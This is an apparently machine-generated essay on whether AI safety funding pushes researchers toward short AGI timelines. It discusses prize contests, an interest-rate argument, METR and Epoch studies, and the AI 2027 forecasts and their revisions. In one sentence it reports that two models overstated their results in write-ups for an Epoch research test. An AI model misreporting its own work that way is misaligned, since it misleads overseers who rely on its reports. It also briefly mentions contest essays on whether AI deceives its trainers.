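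Fear of a rival can also bring in money. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year, $400 million effort to build AI on a new kind of computer. In response, American companies formed a research consortium and the Pentagon started a large programme of its own. The Japanese project fizzled, and in 1992 the New York Times reported that some American computer scientists privately thought their colleagues had exaggerated the threat to get money from Washington. Taylor had heard a similar argument about rivals from people worried about AI risk, who said somebody careless would build AGI soon, so careful people had to build it first and discuss their plans in private.

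Taylor also thought the field punished its doubters. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the 1960s, colleagues at MIT avoided having lunch with him. When Gary Marcus criticised deep learning in 2018, researchers told him to propose an alternative or to make his case at conferences rather than in magazines. She thought the demand for alternatives created a bias, because if critics have to bring their own plan for building AGI, every criticism that gets a hearing comes with a new reason to expect AGI. She attributed the problem to motivated reasoning and didn't think most of the people involved were consciously lying.

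Her funding examples all concern governments paying engineers to build something. They show that optimism helps to win funding for such projects, but not that alarm helps a safety charity raise money. One reader partly addressed this by pointing out that universities and think tanks gain whenever a new technology seems to bring great opportunities and great risks, because people then want their advice.

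Other readers disputed her evidence about critics. Zachary Lipton, whom she had quoted criticizing Marcus, said she had left out context, and she added a note that he agreed with Marcus about the limits of deep learning. Yann LeCun, another critic of Marcus she quoted, was telling the public at the time that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Both may have been unfair to Marcus, but neither was defending short timelines.

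Readers also described incentives that favour long timelines. AI funding collapsed after inflated promises in past "winters", and researchers who remembered them thought a distant date sounded more respectable. A scientist who says AGI is far off but ordinary AI will be enormously useful can attract money with less risk of embarrassment. One reader thought Taylor could have written an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines, but Taylor disagreed.

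About six years later, one of the original commenters wrote that she had badly underestimated AI's practical impact, and that the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. At the end of her essay, Taylor had cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, as a sign that the distortion was having large effects. The ten years don't end until 2029, but progress since the essay has supported the executives' view much more than hers.

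### The Future Fund's offer

If funders only wanted to hear that AGI is near, we wouldn't expect them to pay people to argue the opposite. The FTX Future Fund offered to do that in September 2022. Beckstead and colleagues (2022) published the fund's probabilities in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* and promised $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of those probabilities far enough.

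| Proposition | The fund's probability | Prize for lowering it to | Prize for raising it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |
| Extinction or similar catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI comes by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

The fund defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or AI that changed the world about as much. The prize rose to $1.5 million for moving either the 2043 figure or the catastrophe figure below 3% or above 75%.

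The rules slightly favoured sceptics of early AGI. Lowering the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 10% takes evidence that is 2.25 times as likely if AGI isn't coming by then as if it is. Raising it to 45% takes evidence that is about 3.3 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. The fund also offered $200,000 for the best critique of its position on any of these questions, even if the critique didn't change the fund's estimate.

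The fund acknowledged that the judges had a conflict of interest. Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit to a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events, to award $200,000 or more to any major entries the fund had wrongly passed over. But the fund kept the final decision on its own prizes.

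The Future Fund's stated probabilities are at least as informative as the prizes. One of the richest funders in the field, it put the chance that AGI would not arrive within about twenty years at 80%. The estimates were Nick Beckstead's own. He couldn't rule out AGI in five to ten years, but no argument for it had moved him far. An applicant who wanted to flatter the Future Fund in 2022 therefore had little reason to say that AGI was five years away.

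FTX went bankrupt seven weeks after the announcement. Beckstead resigned along with the rest of the team and wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. The best-funded test of whether a donor would reward scepticism therefore ended without a result.

### The smaller contest that paid out

Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes. Entrants could address the probability of AGI by 2043 or the probability of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. The judges were an anonymous panel of Open Philanthropy employees, whose estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% for the first question and about 5% to 50% for the second. Two thirds of an essay's score depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs, and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

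Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six winners, most of them more sceptical than the judges. One $50,000 first prize went to an essay by three economists arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI for decades. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed an argument that human evolution gives reason to expect a sudden, dangerous jump in AI's abilities. Lower prizes went to essays arguing, for example, that AI is very unlikely to deceive its trainers by default and that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe.

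Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk, which it called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million for the institute's future research, 28 times the contest's whole prize fund, in December 2022, after the tournament ended but before the report came out. In this case at least, a group that produced a result awkward for its funder also had long-term support.

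Only one of the six winning essays was about timelines. Ted Sanders, who co-wrote the entry *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, said he was surprised and disappointed because he had expected the prizes to be split between the questions. His essay, listed in the index *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), won nothing. The judges may have found the essays on risk better. Still, the contest is stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy would pay people to doubt a catastrophe than that it would pay them to doubt that AGI will arrive soon.

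### The argument from interest rates

The winning essay on timelines is *AGI and the EMH*, by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect public information. The essay uses real interest rates, what lenders earn after inflation.

People save because they expect the money to be useful later. Transformative AI would weaken that reason whether it went well or badly. If it made the economy grow by 30% a year, people would expect to be rich soon and would want to spend now, while they were still comparatively poor. If it killed everyone, their savings would go unused. In both cases people would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates.

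Economists express this as r = ρ + σg. Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth rate people expect, and ρ measures how heavily they discount the future, including the chance of dying before it arrives. σ measures how much they want to spread their spending evenly over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If people were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%.

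To account for uncertainty about AGI, Chow and colleagues put probabilities into a fuller version of the formula. They used timelines from Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, which put the chance of transformative AI at 2% a year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036, and 4% a year through 2052. They assumed its arrival would bring an 85% chance of 30% growth and a 15% chance of extinction. The resulting 30-year real interest rate is 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI is impossible. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%.

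A rough calculation explains the extra three points. Cotra's yearly chances of transformative AI compound to about 63% by 2052. If it arrives well before a 30-year bond pays out, the payment is worth almost nothing to the holder, who is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. A 63% chance of this cuts the bond's value to about 37% of what it would otherwise be, and a lender needs roughly 3.3 extra percentage points a year to make up the difference. Because the payment loses nearly all its value whether the holder is dead or rich, raising the risk of extinction from 0% to 100% moves the model's rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

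| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 (the Future Fund's estimate) | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's timelines) | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real interest rates had never gone above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that either transformative AI was further away than many people thought or markets were badly wrong, in which case investors could make perhaps $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds.

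The argument works best against the shortest timelines, because ordinary errors in an economic model can't explain a gap of 13 percentage points. But the Future Fund's own estimate would raise rates by only 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.2 points by which the model overshoots the actual rate without AI. Chow and colleagues reply that the predicted change matters more than the level. That's reasonable in theory, but nobody can observe what the rate would have been if no one had heard of AGI. Low rates in 2022 were therefore strong evidence that investors didn't expect AGI by 2027, but weak evidence about whether they agreed with the Future Fund.

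Investors' expectations may also have been wrong. One objection is that a bet on AGI would pay off just when money stopped mattering, so an investor who foresaw AGI would have little reason to make it. Such an investor might spend more today instead, but no individual spends enough to move the market for government debt. Chow and colleagues answer that, unless AI took over practically overnight, other investors would probably see AGI coming before money stopped mattering, so early investors could sell at a profit.

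### What bond markets have done since

Matthew Barnett raised a different objection, which has become more important, in the discussion of the contest results. He suggested that news of transformative AI could lower interest rates by making people *more* eager to save and invest, because they might expect longer lives or fear missing a chance to become far richer than others.

Interest rates have tended to fall on AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around releases when forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus moved their expected date for AGI earlier.

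In the standard model, a lower interest rate means that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world of unlimited plenty, is less likely. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release would have reduced expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if investors became less hopeful about growth, or less worried about extinction, when better models came out.

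The error may be in the standard model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which people differ in how they gain from AI. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in a model like this, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less. They also mention that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

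Rates have risen overall since 2020, which might seem to support the prize-winning essay, but estimates of the natural rate fell around AI news. The natural rate is the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, and it had risen by about one percentage point. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four estimates of it over the three days around each AI release, and found total declines of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits explained perhaps a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

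Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, has suggested that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to AI, mainly because companies are investing so much in it. But heavy investment can push up interest rates even if nobody expects AGI. In March 2026 Halperin, one of the essay's three authors, was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

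If good news about AI can lower interest rates, low rates are weak evidence against short timelines. The essay was still a serious challenge to short timelines in 2023, and the judges gave it a prize despite objections that were already public.

### Whether the winners changed anyone's mind

Chris Leong, a reader of the announcement, asked how far Open Philanthropy had changed its views. Schukraft, replying for the contest, said that the organisation had no single view and that he wouldn't interpret the winning entries as moving the judges' views "a ton". That is a disappointing result for a contest that gave two thirds of the score for changing a judge's beliefs. Another reader asked which entries had changed which judge's mind, and how. Open Philanthropy doesn't appear to have published the panel's probabilities from after the contest, which would have been its most useful result.

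The loudest complaints were that the judges had been too kind to sceptics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had published a rebuttal of the interest-rate essay, was confused that it had done so well. Geoffrey Miller was surprised that the judges had taken it seriously. Daniel Eth thought it was obvious without any analysis that markets weren't pricing in AGI. Sanders defended the essay, saying that people with a lot of money at stake didn't believe AGI was coming and that this was at least some evidence. In this discussion, the funder was more receptive to long timelines than many of the people around it, so a researcher thinking of publishing one may have had more to fear from colleagues than from the funder.

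The contest doesn't seem to have slowed the grants, which grew about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. But AI also improved quickly over those years, so the growth doesn't show whether donors ignored the winning essays or considered them carefully and then changed course because of new evidence.

### Paying for unwelcome results

A funder's regular grantees provide a better test than occasional prizes, because they have more to lose than prize entrants. In July 2025, METR, the nonprofit that tests advanced models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Its result was awkward for the many short timelines that depend on AI speeding up AI development, a large part of which is programming.

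METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had also predicted large savings.

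In February 2026 METR reported on a later round of the experiment, in which returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. METR published both the earlier slowdown, which suggested longer timelines, and this later result, which suggested shorter ones.

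METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations. In 2024 it secured $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by TED. The trial therefore shows that a safety organisation could publish an unwelcome finding and keep operating, but it isn't a clear test of how Coefficient treats its own grantees.

Epoch AI offers a better test, because it depends heavily on Coefficient's funding. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models, which had the advantage of already knowing about the human method,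 did better but still didn't fully solve the problem.

This counts against the view that AI will take over AI research within months. It's only one task, and newer models may soon do it. But a group whose income depended on short timelines would have had good reason to choose an easier task or to lead with the newer models.

Coefficient Giving had announced Epoch's $68 million renewal the month before. The grant is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years, and Epoch is using it to roughly triple its capacity. Coefficient can't have intended the grant as a reward or punishment for a result that didn't exist yet. The grant protects Epoch for three years, and the next renewal will be better evidence of how Coefficient treats such findings, especially if Epoch keeps finding that AI falls short.

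### Coefficient's reasons for hurrying

The best evidence for the accusation is Coefficient's own account of why it is spending more. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grants wrote in September 2026 that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years, and that this was one reason for larger and faster grants. The writer's timelines had also shortened because of rapid progress, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue and daily use of the tools. The writer added that people who took short timelines seriously "are looking increasingly correct."

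Anyone applying for a grant can read that sentence and learn what the person in charge believes and who that person thinks has been right, though it doesn't require applicants to agree. Coefficient has also made decisions faster, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation to approval. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so an individual's views probably matter more than before.

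In 2025 Coefficient set up a team to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. This doesn't necessarily mean that its staff think an early arrival is likely. Several of Taylor's critics had argued in 2019 that if AGI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each extra year of work is worth more. A donor who gives AGI by 2030 only a 10% chance might sensibly spend a quarter of its budget on that possibility. But the applicants who fit such a programme best will often be people who expect AGI by 2030, so the donor can end up filling the field with them even if it doubts that AGI will come so soon.

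The same post contains evidence against the charge. Its writer is unsure when AGI will arrive and thinks "most of our work is worth doing even under long timelines." Coefficient's other AI teams hedge across different dates. Expected new donations are another reason for the increase, since organisations that grow now will be better able to use money that arrives later. Coefficient was also greatly increasing its spending on global health and farm animal welfare that year, which nobody attributes to AGI.

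Coefficient has also influenced timelines by writing about them. In 2024 Open Philanthropy listed its staff's main work on AI, including five reports on when AGI might come or how fast it might change the world. It added that it had no "institutional view" and that staff and grantees often disagreed. The reports have still been very influential. Beckstead relied heavily on them for the Future Fund's estimates, so two of the field's biggest donors were partly drawing on the same research. Chow and colleagues also used Cotra's dates, while arguing against them.

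Those reports began with fairly long timelines. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued in 2016 that transformative AI had a greater than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson put the chance of AGI by the same year at 8%. If grantees copied their funder, they would have held similarly long timelines until recently, then shortened them as the funder did.

### The missing record of rejections

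Outsiders can't check whether applicants with short timelines are more likely to be funded, because grant databases list only successful applications and no public record shows when rejected applicants expected AGI. If 80% of funded researchers expect AGI by 2035, the funder may prefer such applicants, or 80% of all applicants may have expected it too.

Open Philanthropy's staff have said that they turn down the vast majority of proposals and that most outside guesses about why are wrong. They also say they have funded hundreds of people who disagree with basic premises of their work, including that AI poses a catastrophic risk. A critic in the same discussion thought publicly criticising the main donor could make a grant less likely. Both may be true, since a funder can tolerate disagreement about AI better than criticism of itself.

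A funder could settle much of this by giving an outside researcher confidential access to several years of applications. The researcher would record when each applicant expected AGI, based on the application or anything the applicant had already published. Independent reviewers would then rate the proposals with names and dates removed. The researcher could then check whether, among equally rated proposals on the same subject, those from applicants with shorter timelines were funded more often. The study would need about 600 applications, split evenly between short and long timelines, to detect a difference between success rates of 20% and 30%.

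An experiment would be more convincing. Grantmakers who had agreed to take part would score realistic proposals that were identical except for one line giving the applicant's expected date for AGI, either around 2030 or around 2055. Some projects are more useful if AGI is near, so the test should concentrate on work that is valuable at either date, such as tools for inspecting neural networks. If grantmakers consistently scored the 2030 versions higher, that would be hard to explain as good planning.

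To find out whether applicants respond to such a preference, the researcher could ask them for their timelines again in an anonymous survey. If people wrote 2030 in their applications and 2040 in the survey, they would be exaggerating for money. If the answers matched but grants still went mainly to people who said 2030, funders would be selecting people who already believed in short timelines. The researcher should also follow grantees whose published timelines had lengthened and compare their renewals with those of similar grantees whose timelines hadn't. The survey would also have to reach people who never applied because they assumed they would be rejected.

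## AI 2027 and how its authors changed their forecasts

A study like that would need the funders' files, but one grantee, a small AI forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, has published enough dated forecasts for outsiders to follow the changes. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of 2027. *AI 2027* calls it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). If safety funding produces exaggerated timelines anywhere, it should do so here, because forecasts of powerful AI are the project's main product.

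Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Eli Lifland ranks first on RAND's forecasting leaderboard. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI and founded an AI policy group in Washington, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to make the text more readable.

The project's best-documented income is the grant of about $2 million, mentioned earlier, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. The profit claim is also relevant because of the project's chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer. According to the AI Futures Project, he also helps manage Macroscopic Ventures, which invested early in Anthropic. Vollmer gave feedback on the scenario but didn't write it.

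### A scenario set earlier than its authors' medians

The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI assistants speed up algorithmic progress by 50%. By January 2027 a better model can triple the pace. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder, which does the work of the best human programmers faster and more cheaply, and superintelligence follows within the year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one.

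The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' median forecasts. A median is the date by which a forecaster gives an even chance that something will have happened. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring it to be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said at the launch that the other authors' medians were later than Kokotajlo's, and suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

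Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing. The median moved while they wrote, but they kept the scenario's timeline. They defended 2027 as still the modal year, meaning the single most likely one. For example, someone who gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029 has a mode of 2027 and a median of 2029.

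That is coherent, but few readers will take the year in a title to be a mode. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of doomsday. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that they compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. It also acknowledges that the project hadn't displayed its old medians prominently. A critic could fairly say that the title *AI 2027* exaggerated its authors' beliefs, by one year in Kokotajlo's case and four in Lifland's.

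The project published a more sceptical estimate alongside its own. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

### From task lengths to dates

The forecast relies on a measurement by METR, the nonprofit whose trial found that AI slowed programmers down. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds, say, 80% of the time. That length is the model's time horizon, and time horizons have been doubling every few months.

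One version of the forecasting model extends this trend. The forecaster chooses values for the current horizon, its doubling time, and the horizon a superhuman coder would need. The model counts the doublings in between and converts them into a date, adjusting for AI speeding up AI research. Since every input is uncertain, the model repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from the forecaster's ranges, which gives a spread of dates. A second version starts from RE-Bench, a test of research engineering. It estimates when AI will match top experts on the test, then adds time for everything that makes a real job harder. The two versions gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he thought the model might be missing something.

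The next stage runs from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this would make algorithmic progress only four times as fast, because research also needs judgment and experiments, and each extra coder helps less than the last. Historically about half of AI progress has come from better algorithms and half from more computing power, so they estimate that overall progress would be roughly twice as fast. The faster progress then produces better AI researchers, which speed up progress again.

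### The critique of June 2025

The most thorough attack on the model came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist who went through its code, about 300 lines, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to a "superexponential" curve the model could use for the time horizon, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another reader of the code, agrees that the curve was unjustified. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

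An example with round numbers shows how much the forecast depends on whether doublings speed up. Suppose AI can do 15-minute tasks and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working year, which is 13 doublings away. If every doubling takes five months, that takes 65 months. If the first takes five months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, it takes 37. If AI could only do one-second tasks today, the date would be 50 months later with steady doublings but only eight months later with accelerating ones. Assuming acceleration nearly guarantees an early date whatever AI can do today, so a forecast that assumes it depends mostly on that assumption.

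One argument for some acceleration is that a machine that can do tasks of any length has an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. But this doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is.

The authors corrected some errors and released an updated model in June, but titotal thought these changes dealt with only a minority of the objections. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* disagrees with most of the criticisms and denies that the remaining problems make the model bad. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding bugs and mistakes. The errors they acknowledged include a graph that showed the wrong trajectory.

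In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". It said that nobody knew what horizon full automation of coding required, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagreed strongly about the superexponential curve. The project was conceding much of the case titotal had made a year earlier. This weakens the claim that careful modelling supported 2027 more than it weakens the forecast itself, because the authors had picked the date before they built the finished model.

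### Later, then sooner

Lifland and Kokotajlo have since changed their forecasts in both directions.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The original models and the slowdown in pretraining |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; METR's trial with programmers; discussion with another forecaster |
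| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The new model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in AI agents that write code |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Two further ways of forecasting, with similar results |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028, across all the authors | Within the same range | METR's report on Anthropic |

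The move to longer timelines in 2025 deserves extra weight because AI 2027 was famous and its authors had every reason to defend the year in its title. In July, Lifland lengthened his median forecast by two years, partly because his own model had contained mistakes and partly because the result of METR's trial had gone against his expectations.

The reversal in April 2026 was also based partly on published evidence. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new measurements of Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a faster doubling time for METR's time horizons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the time horizon needed for full coding automation from three years to one year, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time,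 that judgment alone brings his forecast date forward by about half a year.

Choices like this leave a lot of room for bias. In August the authors wrote that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose their inputs. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date, but the agreement is less impressive because the same few people guessed the inputs to all three.

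The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. They now expect AI to make human AI researchers unnecessary in 2027.

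So the model's worst error was on the cautious side. Others read METR's report similarly. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She now works at METR, though not on that report.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, has the best objections. He had largely endorsed the report and then had second thoughts:

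- Faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon master everything else. Progress in other fields may have to wait for data that only the outside world can supply, and METR's report doesn't address that.
- Anthropic probably gave its more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. If that power grew at twice its usual rate, it alone could have sped up progress by 1.24 times.
- Some estimates drew on informal polls in which staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times. Even a sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a speed-up of about 1.3.

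Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people update towards short timelines so much more readily than towards long ones. This criticism applies less to Lifland and Kokotajlo than to most, since they spent much of 2025 lengthening their timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is usually alarmed, also doesn't go as far as they do. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

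The recent dates are also not quite comparable with the older ones. Since August 2026 the forecasts have assumed that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible, an assumption the authors hadn't agreed on before. This will make the forecasts harder to check if governments or companies slow AI down.

### Whether money moved the dates

The public record doesn't show that funding rose or fell with the forecasts. The one large, well-documented grant came from a 2025 round, the same year both men's timelines grew longer. The project went on to publish a new scenario and regular updates in 2026. One grant in one year can't rule out an incentive, but it isn't what you would expect if donors punished people for lengthening their timelines.

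Kokotajlo's history suggests selection, since he had reached a median of 2027 by December 2022, more than a year before anyone drafted the scenario. But he had ties to safety money when he formed his views. His estimate dropped from about 2050 to about 2030 during 2020, and around that time he worked at AI Impacts and then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, both part of the effective altruist world. OpenAI also released GPT-3 that year, which is reason enough for someone to change their mind.

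Lifland has been unusually frank about the changes to his forecast. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were "biased toward / selected for" them. By mid-2024 his median was 2035. He doesn't remember exactly why he had moved it from 2038, but thinks it was at least partly because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. This is a small piece of direct testimony that social influence changed a forecast. It isn't testimony about the influence of money, although donors fund many of the people in that social circle.

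Allied forecasters' estimates are also not independent evidence, because the forecasters were looking at the same data and at each other's views. Redwood Research, which depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving, changed its forecasts at about the same times as the AI 2027 team. Its *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered the odds that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. The later post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* nearly doubled the estimated chance of this happening by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%. Kokotajlo lengthened his own timeline in August 2025 after a conversation with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt.

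### The equity Kokotajlo was ready to lose

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, although he believed he would lose his vested equity. Kevin Roose of the New York Times put its value at about $1.7 million, most of what Kokotajlo owned. After reports of the practice caused an outcry, OpenAI said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

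It is good evidence that he means what he says about OpenAI. It is weaker evidence that he believes his timelines, because the agreement concerned criticism of the company, not dates. A remark from February 2024, recorded in the AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts, is better evidence of that, since people don't usually plan their savings around a date they have invented for donors. He said he expected to need his money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time.

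The sacrifice is also evidence about only one of his possible motives. He gave up money from an AI company, but his later income came from a nonprofit whose reputation depends on a scenario about 2027, and that income could still have swayed him.

None of this bears on whether the date is right. Kokotajlo and Lifland both seem sincere and work on the same model, yet for most of 2025 and 2026 their median forecasts were three to five years apart. Honest forecasters can also draw the wrong line on a graph, as these two did. Sincerity does rule out the crude version of the accusation, in which the authors privately expect AGI much later than they say.

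### What came true

AI 2027 made many specific predictions, so its authors could grade them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and found most of the other predictions on schedule. By August the estimate was 70–90%.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
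| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI did in October 2025 |
| Coding automation begins to pay off in early 2026 | The authors judge this "very on-point" |
| China merges its AI research into one national effort from mid-2026 | No sign of it |
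| The leading company can keep out criminal gangs and disloyal insiders by mid-2026 | The authors think not, if AI agents count |

Authors grading themselves can choose which predictions to count and how to average them. An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was if anything more favourable, putting reality about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025. The blog Second Thoughts was more critical, noting that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up of AI research, which drives the scenario, stood at only 17% of the prediction. This was a strong criticism at the time, but if the estimate in METR's November report is right, the speed-up is now ahead of schedule, at least at Anthropic.

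On this record, AI 2027 was perhaps 10% to 35% too fast about 2025 and the first half of 2026, a modest error for the kind of forecast that Sacks declared a failure in August 2025. Most other people expected too little progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had expected much too little, and AI experts too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much, and only by a little. Benjamin Todd co-founded an effective altruist careers charity and had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he isn't a neutral scorer, although he marks his own forecasts down for being too slow.

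The scenario's chapters for 2026 cover coding, hacking and jobs, but don't include AI settling famous conjectures. An AI-assisted counterexample had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions by July 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. These results count against the view that AI 2027 overrated what AI could do by the end of 2026.

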